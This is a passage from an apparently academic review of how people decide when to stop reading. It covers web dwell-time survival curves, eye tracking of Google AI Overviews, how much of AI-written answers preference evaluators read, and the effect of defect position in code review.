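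Duggan and Payne did not test this prediction, because everyone in their experiments had about the same amount of time. Wilkinson and colleagues varied the time, but they compared how people divided it between easy and hard texts, not how good a passage had to be for people to keep reading. The threshold account also does not specify how readers set the threshold, what they monitor or how large a patch is. Pierce and Ollason objected to this kind of freedom.

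### A model without a fixed threshold

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, built a computer simulation of a reader that tries to understand as much as possible with limited vision, memory and time. At each step it can continue, skip ahead, go back or stop, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value. Unlike a satisficer, which judges a text by what it has yielded so far, the simulated reader has no preset threshold and decides whether to stop based on what further reading is likely to add.

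The model works on three levels, which deal with letters in a word, words in a sentence and sentences in a text. At the lowest level, the simulated reader keeps a probability for each word it might be looking at. When it sees some letters *I*, it updates the probability *b*(*w*) of each candidate word *w* by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*w*) ∝ P(*I* | *w*) *b*(*w*)

The simulated reader earns 100 points for identifying the word correctly, loses 100 for a mistake and loses 0.1 for each step. A reward one step later counts for 99% of its present value. If the reader's best guess has a 95% chance of being right, stopping now earns 90 points on average, and one more look before stopping is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise that chance above about 95.5%. If the best guess has only a 60% chance, raising it to 60.2% is enough. The stopping point therefore depends on how likely the best guess is to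 be right and how much further looking is expected to raise that chance, so the researchers do not have to specify it.

Working out the best policy for a whole text this way would be impractical, so Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the program improves its choices by trial and error. They did not train it on human reading. They compared its behaviour with eight sets of human data, including word-by-word eye movements, rereading of ambiguous sentences and how much people remembered of easier and harder texts. The simulated reader reproduced most of the familiar patterns, such as looking longer at long and rare words, skipping short and common ones more often, and going back more often when a sentence was ambiguous.

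One of the eight data sets came from a new experiment on time pressure. Bai and colleagues recruited 39 people to read short texts with limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds. They got usable eye-movement data from 28 people and comprehension results from 32. With 30 seconds instead of 90, people read faster (191 words a minute compared with 166), skipped more words (39%, up from 31%) and went back less often. Their score on multiple-choice questions fell from 83% to 59%. The simulated reader changed in the same directions, although its drop in free recall was not quite statistically significant.

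Bai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.9999 between the human and simulated averages in this experiment, but this is weak evidence for the model because the calculation combines reading speeds of well over 100 words a minute with proportions between 0 and 1. Any model that got the speeds about right would have a very high correlation. Bai and colleagues also tuned several of the model's settings to the time-pressure results, so the agreement shows that the model can reproduce how people adapt to a deadline, but not that it predicted this in advance.

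They also tested altered versions of the model. A version with unlimited memory answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 72% for people, and rarely went back to earlier text. Versions that gave little weight to future rewards got stuck near the beginning of a sentence or a text. These comparisons suggest that limited memory and weighing future rewards both matter, but they did not include a satisficing model with a threshold.

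The two accounts should differ most on a text like the earlier proof, whose value lay entirely in its last line, because only a reader who looks ahead would have a reason to finish it. If the returns from reading a text only diminish, both kinds of reader may leave at almost the same time. Most of the evidence for satisficing comes from situations that either account could explain.

The model has also not been tested on the decision to abandon a document. In its ordinary version, the simulated reader receives a large penalty for stopping before the end of the text. The time-pressure version adds a reward for getting further and gives the simulated reader only one text at a time. Bai and colleagues' results therefore concern how people skip and reread within a text, whereas Reader and Payne's participants could switch texts whenever they liked.

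## How long people stay on web pages and how far they scroll

Web browsers can record millions of decisions to leave a page, made by people pursuing their own goals, while laboratory experiments follow a few dozen people through assigned texts. The browser records contain dwell times, the time between opening a page and leaving it, but they don't show what people read or why they left.

### Survival curves and hazard

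Suppose 100 people open a page and leave it as follows.

| Seconds since opening | Still there at the start | Leave during the interval | Share of those present who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 10 to 20 | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 20 to 30 | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| 30 to 40 | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| 40 to 50 | 30 | 3 | 10% |

The second column traces the survival curve, the share of readers still there after a given time. The last column approximates the hazard, the rate at which the readers who remain are leaving at a given moment. (The exact hazard refers to an instant, so a statistician would make the intervals shorter and shorter.)

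The hazard in the table falls over time, so someone who has stayed 40 seconds is much less likely to leave in the next ten than someone who has just arrived. The number of departures would fall even if the hazard were constant. If 100 people arrived and 20% of those still present left in every interval, departures would drop from 20 to 16 to about 13 because fewer people remained.

Engineers often describe how long machine parts last with the Weibull distribution, which has two settings, a scale *s* and a shape *k*. Applied to a web page, it gives the share of visitors still there at time *t* as *e*^(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*), and the hazard as

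*h*(*t*) = (*k*/*s*) (*t*/*s*)^(*k*−1)

The scale is the time by which 63% of visitors have left, whatever the shape. The shape determines whether the hazard rises or falls over time. With a scale of 70 seconds, the hazard per second is as follows:

| Seconds on the page | *k* = 0.65 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
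| 120 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

When *k* is 1, a visitor's chance of leaving in the next moment doesn't depend on how long they have stayed. When *k* is above 1, that chance rises the longer they stay, as parts that wear out become more likely to fail with age. When *k* is below 1, the chance falls the longer they stay.

### Two billion page visits

In *Understanding Web Browsing Behaviors through Weibull Analysis of Dwell Time*, Liu, White and Dumais (2010) fitted these curves to two weeks of records from a browser plug-in whose users had agreed to share their data. They kept only pages with at least 10,000 visits, leaving 205,873 pages and more than two billion dwell times. For each page, they fitted the curve to 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. The Weibull curve fitted better than a constant hazard on about 86% of pages.

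The fitted Weibull curves had a shape parameter below 1 on 98.5% of pages, which means visitors became less likely to leave the longer they stayed. The scale parameter was 70 seconds or less on 80% of pages, so according to the curves, at least 63% of visitors to those pages left within 70 seconds.

The hazard fell more steeply for some subjects than for others. Among the ten most common categories, the median shape ranged from 0.65 for education pages to 0.80 for pages about vehicles. The hazard therefore drops by about 22% on a typical education page, and 13% on a typical vehicle page, each time the length of a stay doubles. Financial, science and computing pages were near the education end of the range, and entertainment, travel and relationships pages were near the vehicle end. Liu and colleagues suggested that people screen less entertaining pages more harshly.

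The data have two limitations as evidence about documents. Pages with 10,000 visits from plug-in users in a fortnight are very popular, and many people may have visited them to use a service or reach another page rather than to read. The researchers also had to drop the last page of every session, because there was no later page view to mark when the visitor left. Those pages may often have been the ones that gave people what they wanted.

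### Does a falling hazard contradict the theorem?

Under the marginal value theorem, a reader has more reason to leave as the marginal rate falls towards the average rate. A reader who followed the theorem exactly would have a hazard of zero until the best leaving time and would then leave at once. If the reader's timing were imprecise, the hazard would rise as that time approached. Liu and colleagues found that the hazard instead fell over time on nearly every page.

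But they measured the hazard of a crowd, which can fall when nobody's own hazard does. Suppose half the visitors to a page leave at a rate of 6 a minute, so that they stay 10 seconds on average, and half leave at 0.5 a minute and stay 2 minutes on average. Neither rate ever changes. With *t* in minutes, the hazard of the whole group is

*h*(*t*) = (6*e*^(−6*t*) + 0.5*e*^(−0.5*t*)) / (*e*^(−6*t*) + *e*^(−0.5*t*))

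| Seconds since opening | Visitors still there | Share of them who are quick leavers | Group hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 3.25 |
| 15 | 55% | 20% | 1.61 |
| 30 | 41% | 6% | 0.83 |
| 60 | 30% | 0.4% | 0.52 |

The group hazard starts halfway between the two rates and ends close to the lower one. This drop is a sorting effect, because almost all the quick leavers have gone by the end.

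The individual rates don't have to be constant, either. The 100 people in the first table could each have a different best leaving time because they wanted different things from the page. If each left at exactly that time, they would all be following the theorem, and the group's hazard would still fall from 40% to 10%.

A falling hazard neither refutes nor supports the theorem, since a suitable spread of best leaving times could produce any dwell-time curve. Explaining every curve this way would be what Pierce and Ollason complained of.

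Liu and colleagues described both explanations for a falling hazard but did not separate them. In engineering, the hazard usually falls because of sorting, as parts with hidden defects fail early and leave the sound ones behind. For browsing, they proposed "screen-and-glean", in which a visitor first skims a page to judge whether it is worth reading and then, if it is, reads it more fully. The visitor's own hazard would fall after the skim. The basic theorem leaves out this change because it assumes that readers already know the gain curve. A reader who must find out how good a page is could sensibly become less likely to leave after a promising first look.

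We can't tell which of the two explanations is right from how well the Weibull curve fits, because any Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1 is identical to the curve from some mixture of visitors who each leave at a constant rate.

### Separating sorting from change

Several findings suggest that sorting accounts for at least part of the pattern. *Predicting Session Length in Media Streaming* (2017) describes later research that found different distributions of dwell times after satisfying and disappointing clicks on search results. Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, read the Weibull results as a mixture of bad pages, which people leave within seconds, and good pages, which may hold them for several minutes. It added that each visitor decides which pages are good. Visitors also differ in their habits. In *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020),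 a study of a news app, people who read similar articles had similar dwell times, and those who habitually stayed only briefly kept using the app.

Differences between people can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Not Quite the Average*, Weinreich, Obendorf and colleagues (2008) logged the everyday browsing of 25 volunteers and found that each person's stays were mostly very short, with a long tail of longer ones. But each volunteer visited many pages for different reasons, so the sorting could still be happening between one person's visits.

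There is also some evidence that people change how they read during a visit. The skimmers Duggan and Payne tracked seemed to glance over a whole page before settling down to read, much as screen-and-glean suggests. However, they had been told to skim and had no other document to switch to.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need many visits by the same people to comparable pages for the same purpose. In such visits, each person's hazard would stay flat or rise if sorting explained everything, but would still fall if screening explained it. *Fragmented Visual Attention in Web Browsing* comes closer to this than page logs do because each person supplied many visits. It tracked the eyes of 18 people browsing newsfeeds and fitted Weibull curves to their visits to individual items. But a person may want one item more than another, and the analysis would have to allow for that.

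Eye movements in the first few seconds could also test these explanations. People who will stay may read differently from the start under pure sorting, whereas under screen-and-glean they would first skim like everyone else and slow down only after deciding to stay.

### Where the 28% figure comes from

Writers on web design often say that visitors read at most 28% of the words on a page. The figure is based on data that Weinreich and colleagues collected in the winter of 2004–05, covering 137,272 page visits over an average of 105 days per person. Half of all visits lasted less than 9.4 seconds and a quarter less than 4, while nearly 10% lasted more than two minutes. On pages people had not seen before, the median was 12.4 seconds. New pages that people left within 12 seconds had 430 words on average, which would take almost two minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

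Some of the long stays were not spent reading. Of the first visits that lasted more than two minutes, a fifth lasted between 30 minutes and five days, most likely because someone had left a window open in the background. Unattended windows also make the hazard fall, since a page that nobody is looking at tends to stay open.

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen calculated the 28% figure from the part of the data he obtained. In *How Little Do Users Read?* (2008), he removed visits shorter than 4 seconds or longer than 10 minutes and pages with fewer than 20 words, leaving 45,237 page views. He assumed that people read 250 words a minute and spent the whole visit reading. On that basis, a visitor to a page of average length, 593 words, would have time to read 28% of it. Because people also look at pictures and menus, he thought the true figure was more likely to be 20%.

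His published formula gives a different answer. It allows 25 seconds per page plus 4.4 seconds for every 100 words, or about 51 seconds for a 593-word page. At 250 words a minute, a person could read 213 words in that time, or 36% of the page. He also wrote that people read half the words only on pages of 111 words or fewer, but under the formula they would have time to read all 111. He doesn't explain the discrepancy in the article.

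"At most" also depends on the assumed reading speed. Someone skimming at 500 words a minute could look over twice as many words in the same time, though less thoroughly. An average of 28% could come from everyone reading about a quarter of each page, or from a few people reading everything while most read almost nothing.

Later sources repeated the figure without these qualifications. Nielsen had noted that 4.4 seconds is enough time to read 18 of every 100 words added to a page. *How do people use the web?*, a page of US government writing advice, presented this as a finding that people read about 18% of a page. The University of Michigan Library's *People Don't Read on the Web* attributed a figure of under 20% to an eye-tracking study, although Nielsen had written that the study did not use eye tracking.

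### Scroll depth and the F-pattern

Dwell time shows how long a page was open but not which part was on the screen. Scroll depth, the furthest point a visitor reaches, provides some of that information. According to the University of Michigan Library, the analytics company Chartbeat examined *Slate* and other sites in 2013 and found that most visitors scrolled through about 50% to 60% of an article. How far people scrolled did not correlate with how often they shared it.

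Scroll depth can overstate or understate how much of a page someone has read. Someone who scrolls straight to the bottom to look for a comment section scores 100% without reading a paragraph, while someone who reads every word on a large screen may score zero because they never needed to scroll.

In the volunteers' browsing, 76.5% of the links they clicked were visible without scrolling. Even when they stayed on a page for less than 12 seconds, more than 20% of the links they clicked were further down, so people evidently scroll to find links during some short visits.

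*How Users Read on the Web* (Nielsen, 1997) reported that in early user tests, 79% of people always scanned a new page and only 16% read it word by word. Later eye-tracking studies, which show more directly where people look, found an F-pattern, in which people look mostly at the top and left of a page, at headings and at the first words of lines. *How people read*, from Readability Guidelines, dates the first study of this pattern to 2006 and lists a 2017 update that added other patterns.

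The F-pattern usually appears on a heat map that adds up many people's eye movements, so it has the same weakness as the group hazard. If half the visitors read the first paragraph carefully and left, and the other half read everything, the map would be brightest at the top even though nobody had skimmed. Early departures can't explain why the left side is brighter than the right, but short lines and headings can partly explain it because they leave less text on the right. Researchers have to examine each person's path separately to show that individual readers skim in an F.

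### Eye tracking with AI search summaries

In *An Eye Tracking Study*, a 2026 paper from the information-retrieval conference SIGIR, Allawati, McKay and colleagues measured how people look at AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google now places at the top of many results pages. Thirty-six people, most of them under 29 and all with degrees, each completed ten search tasks, such as finding out how much the average American gives to charity. Each task used a copy of a real Google results page with an overview above ten ordinary results. Participants had no time limit and could open the results but not change the query.

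People looked at the overview for an average of 27.3 seconds per page and at all ten results combined for 14.8 seconds, although the results contained 2.8 times as many words. They spent 59% of their total looking time on the overview and 9% on the first result.

Dividing viewing time by length gives 170 milliseconds per word for the overview, 100 for the first result and 34 for the ten results as a whole. Reading at 240 words a minute takes 250 milliseconds per word. The average person therefore looked at the overview for about two thirds of the time a full reading would take, or rather more if the eyes' movements between words are counted. This is far more thorough than Nielsen's 28% would suggest. However, the figures imply overviews of only about 160 words, so we can infer little from them about how much of a 1,200-word answer a paid evaluator would read.

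The overview's position must account for some of this attention. Over the whole session, people spent about 340 seconds looking at the parts of pages visible without scrolling and 82 seconds looking at the rest. Allawati and colleagues think interest also mattered, because in an earlier study with advertisements at the top, people looked most at the first ordinary result, not the advertisements. That comparison is only suggestive, since people may have learned to ignore advertisements in particular. A direct test would put the overview below the results for some people.

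The times also depended on the task. When people only had to find a fact, they looked at the overview for 32.9 seconds and the results for 13.5. When they had to understand something, the times were 25.9 and 18.5 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Looking time is a poor measure of approval. People looked longer at the ordinary results when they rated them less relevant, perhaps because they had to search harder for an answer. Of the 33 people who commented on trust, 12 trusted the overviews more than the ordinary results, 15 trusted them less, and the rest were undecided or saw no difference.

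### The claim that people read only a third

A 2025 study appears to show much shallower reading. In the trade-press article *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, Goodwin reported a median scroll depth of 30% within the overviews and cautioned that the sample was too small for broad conclusions. Kevin Indig originally reported the study in *The first-ever UX Study of Google’s AI Overviews*, an article in the newsletter Growth Memo. He and Eric van Buskirk, who directed the study, both work in search marketing. The sponsors of Indig's article sell links to websites and help companies appear in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in its advice that brands should appear near the top of an overview.

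The study had a reasonable design. The researchers recruited 69 US adults online in March and April 2025 and had them carry out eight live Google searches on their own phones or computers while thinking aloud. Six of the searches produced an overview. Three coders watched the recordings and noted how far each person scrolled within it, which gave about 350 observations. The coders recorded only elements that held a person's attention for about 5 seconds or more, so the observations exclude people who ignored an overview.

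Growth Memo gives a median scroll depth of 30% and an average of 75%, but at least one of these figures must be wrong, and the article provides no way to tell which. If the median is 30%, at least half the values are 30% or lower, and the others can't exceed 100%, so the average can't be higher than 65%. The averages for five types of search range from 34% to 54%, which also makes an overall average of 75% very unlikely. The article attributes the gap between the median and the average to a few outliers, but outliers can't produce a gap this large when no value can exceed 100%.

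Even if the median is right, it does not show that people read only a third of the overview. On the study's scale, 0% means that a person never scrolled inside the overview, but they could still have read whatever was already on the screen. According to the article, 88% of users clicked "show more" to expand a shortened overview, which makes it less likely that most lost interest near the top.

The comparisons between tasks are more useful, provided that the same error doesn't affect them. People scrolled further for health questions (52% on average) than for discount codes (34%), as we would expect if missing something matters more for health questions. People who scrolled further also tended to trust the overview more (correlation 0.38). Reading more may have increased their trust, or those who already trusted the overview may have had more reason to continue.

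Indig (2026), in *Users behave differently in AI Overviews vs. AI Mode*, analysed 846,000 search sessions, but used click records, which can't show where in a summary anyone stopped reading, however large the sample. Allawati and colleagues had equipment that could show this, but they added up looking time for each overview as a whole. Their average of 170 milliseconds per word could mean that most people read the first two thirds and stopped, or that they skimmed from beginning to end. Matching each eye movement to the word beneath it would show which.

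## How much of a model's answer evaluators read

Researchers have recorded word by word how people read AI-written answers while judging them, but most of those answers were much shorter than the 1,200 words an evaluator may face. In the largest comparison study, people skipped more words towards the end of an answer and in the answers they rejected, though the recordings do not show why.

### Answers revealed by mouse

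The closest match to the evaluator's job is PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis, Walker and colleagues described in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). They took 1,000 pairs of answers from a public collection of preference comparisons and recruited 300 people online to judge ten pairs each, so three people judged each pair. The prompt and both answers were blurred except around the mouse cursor. The software counted a word as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

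The recordings show participants looking at an average of 55% of the words in an answer and 59% of the words in a prompt. Participants were instructed to read both answers carefully. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognised the weaker answer partway through and saw no need to finish it.

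The paper reports average skipping of 21.71 in rejected answers and 15.63 in chosen ones, but doesn't give the unit. Rejected answers averaged 130 words and chosen ones 142. If the figures are word counts, participants skipped about 17% of a typical rejected answer and 11% of a chosen one. If they are percentages, participants skipped 22% and 16%. Neither reading fits a coverage of 55%, which implies that participants skipped about 61 words in an average answer. The figures may count a narrower kind of skipping, such as words left unread at the very end. The difference between rejected and chosen answers is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), and length can't explain it, since the chosen answers had more words to skip. But we can't work out from these figures how much less of the rejected answers people read.

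Participants who reached the same verdict on a pair had covered about as much of the text as those who disagreed, at 58% of the words on average compared with 57%. Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and moved between the prompt and the answers a little more.

The blurred display could have changed how people read. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 people commented on the mouse tracking, and seven of them complained that it slowed them down. Even 315 milliseconds per word is only 190 words a minute, compared with the usual 240. In the earlier example of a 10-point document, the theorem predicted that slower delivery would make people leave after reading a smaller share of the content, so coverage might be higher on an ordinary screen. Blurring also hides the headings and bold text that show what is coming, and it prevents people from glancing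 over the page before they start reading.

Payment may also have affected how much participants read. They received $3 for a short tutorial and ten pairs, however long they took, so reading less raised their hourly pay. Each set of ten contained 3,000 to 3,500 words. At 190 words a minute, someone who read every word would have earned roughly $10 an hour, not counting time spent on the tutorial.

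### How many words ordinary reading skips

Readers skip many words, especially short and common ones, even in a text they finish, so a coverage of 55% does not mean that people missed 45% of the content. To interpret the figure, we need to compare it with the coverage of answers that people almost certainly read to the end.

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people with master's degrees or higher as they read answers averaging 58 words. Participants saw and rated two answers one at a time, then chose between them. Their eyes paused on about 49% of the words. This is slightly lower than the coverage in PreferRead, although few people would abandon a 58-word answer that they were about to rate. An eye tracker and a mouse cursor don't measure quite the same thing, but PreferRead's average is evidently compatible with people reading nearly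 all of an answer.

The position of the skipped words is better evidence that people stopped early, because people who read a whole text should skip words more evenly throughout it. But the averages, like heat maps of web pages, can't show whether some participants stopped halfway while others finished, or whether most sped up as they read.

In OASST-ETC, people spent more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. The difference was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it seems to conflict with PreferRead. One possible explanation is that badly written sentences take longer to read, and people read them anyway when the answer is only a few lines long. With a longer answer, they might give up instead, so time per word and coverage can move in opposite directions.

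Studies in this area often use very short texts because they make eye tracking easier. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used passages averaging 65 words so that each would fit on one screen. The 38 students in the study spent about 21 seconds on each passage, which is enough to read all of it at 180 words a minute. Such experiments can show how eye movements relate to preference, but they give people little reason to stop reading early.

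### Webcam recordings of conversations

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural setting. Its dataset, IFLLM, comes from 59 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers picked a topic they wanted to know more about and asked AI models at least three questions. They scored a single answer in 641 tasks and compared two side by side in 695. The text was not blurred, and long answers scrolled inside a box. About ten times a second, the task website recorded the mouse position and estimated from the worker's webcam where they were looking.

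Workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer. With short answers, they soon reached the end and reread what they had seen. With longer ones, they spent more of their time on the early part and moved on more gradually. Chang and colleagues plotted these movements against the share of the session elapsed, and a session could include time spent rating answers or typing the next question. The averages therefore don't show what percentage of an answer people read.

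Workers differed a great deal in how they read. Chang and colleagues grouped similar gaze patterns and found that workers in one group read steadily to the end, while those in another read to a certain point and then turned back. Workers in a third group barely read the answer at all.

They also tested whether reading behaviour could reveal which answer a worker preferred. Models given only the question and the two answers identified the preferred answer about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A model that also used gaze and mouse data was right 64% of the time. One useful measure was the furthest point a worker reached. The further a worker had read in the right-hand answer, the more likely the model was to predict that the worker preferred it, although the effect levelled off for those who had read very little or nearly all of it.

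Workers in the study probably read more thoroughly than they would in a paid evaluation job, because they chose the topics and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. This minimum is weak, since someone who asked three questions and received two answers to each could meet it by spending 15 seconds per answer. But workers gained nothing by leaving before the 90 seconds were up, so they had little reason not to read.

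The screening of workers is a more serious problem for estimating how much people read. Chang and colleagues set minimums for the amount of gaze recorded inside the answer boxes and for the share of each answer that a worker viewed. Of the original 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one minimum. After checking workers' written summaries of their conversations, the researchers removed 24 workers, along with 9.4% of the tasks. This removed some of the people who read least, though it was a sensible way to improve the data for training a model. Other workers may have fallen below a minimum only because their webcams tracked them badly. The sample is also less varied than it appears, since 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks.

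### From short answers to long reports

Neither PreferRead nor IFLLM shows how much people would read of a report several thousand words long. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of the items in their source, and the longest answer they kept had 338 words, which someone could read on an ordinary screen in under a minute and a half.

PreferRead's participants looked at 55% of the words in answers that averaged 136 words, or about 75 words per answer. An estimate for longer texts depends heavily on what stays constant as length increases. Evaluators of a 3,000-word report would look at 1,650 words if the share stayed at 55%, but only 2.5% of the report if the number of words stayed at 75. Both assumptions are extreme. IFLLM suggests that attention becomes more concentrated near the beginning as answers get longer, which counts against a constant share, but it doesn't show how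 quickly coverage falls.

The layout of a long report also lets readers jump to a table or conclusion, so the words they look at may be scattered throughout the report. The furthest point they reach is therefore a less reliable guide to what they have read than it is in a short answer.

### Low gain or a settled verdict

An evaluator could stop partway through an answer because it yields too little to be worth the time, as the marginal value theorem assumes. The evaluator could also stop because they are already sure which answer is better, even if the one they are reading still has plenty of useful information.

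Either reason could explain why people skipped more of the rejected answers in PreferRead. People who leave when the gain is low will leave a poor answer sooner than a rich one, as in the earlier example of two documents, and they will usually reject the poor one. People who stop when their verdict is settled may reject an answer after finding a serious fault near the top, but they have to read all of an answer to be sure it has no such fault.

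A simple model shows how a verdict can settle. Suppose an evaluator begins undecided and reads paragraphs from both answers. If each paragraph favours the better answer with probability *p*, then by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds on the answer it favours by

*p* / (1 − *p*)

The evaluator stops when one answer is at least 90% likely to be better, which means odds of 9 to 1. When the answers differ clearly and *p* is 0.8, each paragraph multiplies the odds by 4, so the evaluator needs a lead of two paragraphs, which takes about 3 paragraphs to reach on average. When the answers are closely matched and *p* is 0.6, each paragraph multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the evaluator needs a lead of six. That takes about 25 paragraphs on average, which might be all of both answers.

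In this model, how much people read depends on how much the two answers differ in quality. Under the theorem, it depends on how rich each answer is and what else the evaluator could be doing. Suppose some evaluators read a weak answer and then a strong one, while others read two equally strong answers. If evaluators stop once they have settled on a verdict, they should read less of the second answer when the first was weak. If they stop when they gain little from reading further, they should read about as much of the second answer in both cases, provided it repeats equally little of what they have already read.

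The theorem predicts that evaluators will read more of each answer when the wait before the next pair is longer. An evaluator who stops at 90% confidence would stop in the same place however long the wait, because waiting doesn't change the evidence about which answer is better. Varying the wait would be another way to test which explanation is right, but PreferRead and IFLLM did not vary it.

The test would be more informative if the wait had no effect, because that would count against low gain as the explanation. If people read more when the wait was longer, they might be following the theorem, or they might have decided to aim for 95% confidence because there was no hurry. The two explanations differ only if gain means useful content. If it means the chance of improving the verdict, as in Pirolli's measure of the value of information, they are hard to separate because a settled verdict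 is a case of zero gain.

In PreferRead, participants reread part of the text in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who reread anything, 74% finished by returning to their chosen answer, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check. Low gain doesn't explain this behaviour well, because a second reading adds little useful content. Participants seem instead to have nearly decided and to want to be sure.

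The comparison between participants who agreed and those who disagreed is harder to interpret. The pairs they disagreed on were presumably closer in quality, so participants should have taken longer to choose. They did read those pairs more slowly and switch between the texts more often, but they didn't read noticeably more of the words.

### Whether reading more changes the preference

Both explanations so far assume that an answer's quality affects how much of it people read, but how much they read could also affect how good they think it is. Suppose two answers contain the same ten useful points, and an evaluator who is losing concentration finds seven in one and four in the other. The evaluator may prefer the first because it seemed to offer more. The records would show less reading of the rejected answer, even though it was just as good and the evaluator hadn't yet judged it when they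 stopped reading.

Chang and colleagues say reading and preference are linked because people tend to finish an answer they like. That is plausible, but their data would look much the same if people came to like an answer because they had read more of it. A model can predict a preference from the furthest point a reader reached, but that doesn't show whether the preference or the reading came first.

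Evaluators who go back to check the answer they chose will uncover words they skipped the first time. This raises that answer's coverage after the decision, so at least part of the difference in PreferRead could be a result of the verdict. Comparing only the first visit to each answer would remove most of this effect.

Comparing what people read with other people's preferences would help with both problems. OASST-ETC took its labels for preferred and rejected answers from the original dataset, not from the 24 people whose eyes the researchers tracked, so those people's reading habits could not have caused the labels. PreferRead would allow a similar check, since three people judged each pair. If one person skipped more of the answer that the other two had rejected, that person's own preference could not be the whole explanation. An experiment that randomly chose one answer for each evaluator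 to finish before deciding would give clearer evidence. If evaluators then tended to prefer the answer they had to finish, reading more would have to be one of the causes.

### Planted defects in code review

Code review is similar work, and researchers can plant errors in the code and control where reviewers encounter them. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five files of similar length. They hid one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the developers. One defect denied some customers a discount they should have received according to the documentation. The other, a missing "break" instruction, doubled the shipping charge for British addresses.

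| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

File position had a statistically significant effect on whether developers found the discount error, but not on whether they found the missing "break". Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when it was in the last file, which means the chance of finding it fell by about two fifths. They suggest that the errors may differ because developers can recognize a missing "break" from its familiar pattern but have to compare the code with the documentation to find the discount error. If so, readers who skim a long AI answer would catch obvious errors anywhere but miss errors of reasoning near the end. However,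 developers found both defects more often in the first file, and the difference between the two effects is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The results for the two defects suggest that a file's position affected whether developers found its defect. Thirty-four developers found only the defect in the first file, and 16 found only the one in the last. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The first file was on the screen for 8.58 minutes on average, compared with 6.09 for the last. Because the researchers assigned the order at random, the quality of the files cannot explain why developers found fewer defects in the last one. Most developers still said afterwards that position had made no difference to whether they found the defects.

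The experiment also offers some evidence about whether people stop looking for problems once they have reached a verdict. Of the 60 developers who found the serious defect in the first file, 26 (43%) also found the one in the last file, compared with 16 of the 46 (35%) who had missed the first. If finding one defect had satisfied developers that they had done their job, the first group should have done worse. Fregnan and colleagues also found no sign in their own test that finding one defect affected the chance of finding the other. But a code reviewer is supposed to report every defect, while an evaluator choosing between two answers may need only one serious error to decide.

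Records of real projects suggest that position has a much smaller effect on the final result. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. When developers changed a file again in the next pull request, the share of those later changes that fixed bugs rose from 56.7% for files listed first to 61.5% for files listed thirtieth. The correlation between a file's position and later bug fixes was only 0.022, so position accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation.

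These records are a weaker test of how reviewers read than Fregnan and colleagues' experiment. Only a very large pull request has a thirtieth file, so part of the small rise may reflect the size of the change. Reviewers also don't always follow the list. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6% departed from alphabetical order. A later bug fix doesn't prove that the earlier reviewers could have seen the problem. The experiment shows that people can miss a defect because of its position, but the records suggest that position accounts for little of the difference between files in practice.

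Reviewers seem to pay less attention to each file when there are more files to review. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. However, comments are an imperfect measure of reading, since a reviewer may read a file closely and find nothing to comment on.

### Judges of search results

People who test search engines read documents and decide whether each one is relevant to a query. *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement* (2018) tracked the eyes of people doing this task and describes how they first made a preliminary judgment of relevance, then read on with that judgment in mind.

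If evaluators of AI answers read in the same way, they may keep reading after an early verdict but look for different things, perhaps checking an answer they already favour or searching for faults in one they doubt. The simple model above leaves this out because it treats every paragraph as equally reliable evidence, whatever the evaluator already believes.

The researchers also found that document features unrelated to the query predicted attention better than query-related features. SNIF-ACT measures scent relative to the reader's goal, so it would leave out much of what guided these readers.

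Relevance judges may also keep reading longer than the search users they stand in for. *Relevance and Effort*, by Yilmaz, Verma and colleagues, notes that judges learn to search for evidence of relevance and can spend a long time on a complicated document. Ordinary users tend to give up if they don't see such evidence quickly. The theorem offers one reason for the difference. A user can go to another result at once, but a judge must give a verdict on this document before moving on, which is harder without enough evidence.

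Verma, Yilmaz and Craswell (2016) later asked judges to rate effort as well as relevance. Among equally relevant documents, the effort of finding the relevant part affected users' satisfaction and which document they preferred. A judge who finds the right passage on the ninth page may therefore mark a document as highly relevant when most users would have stopped reading before that page.

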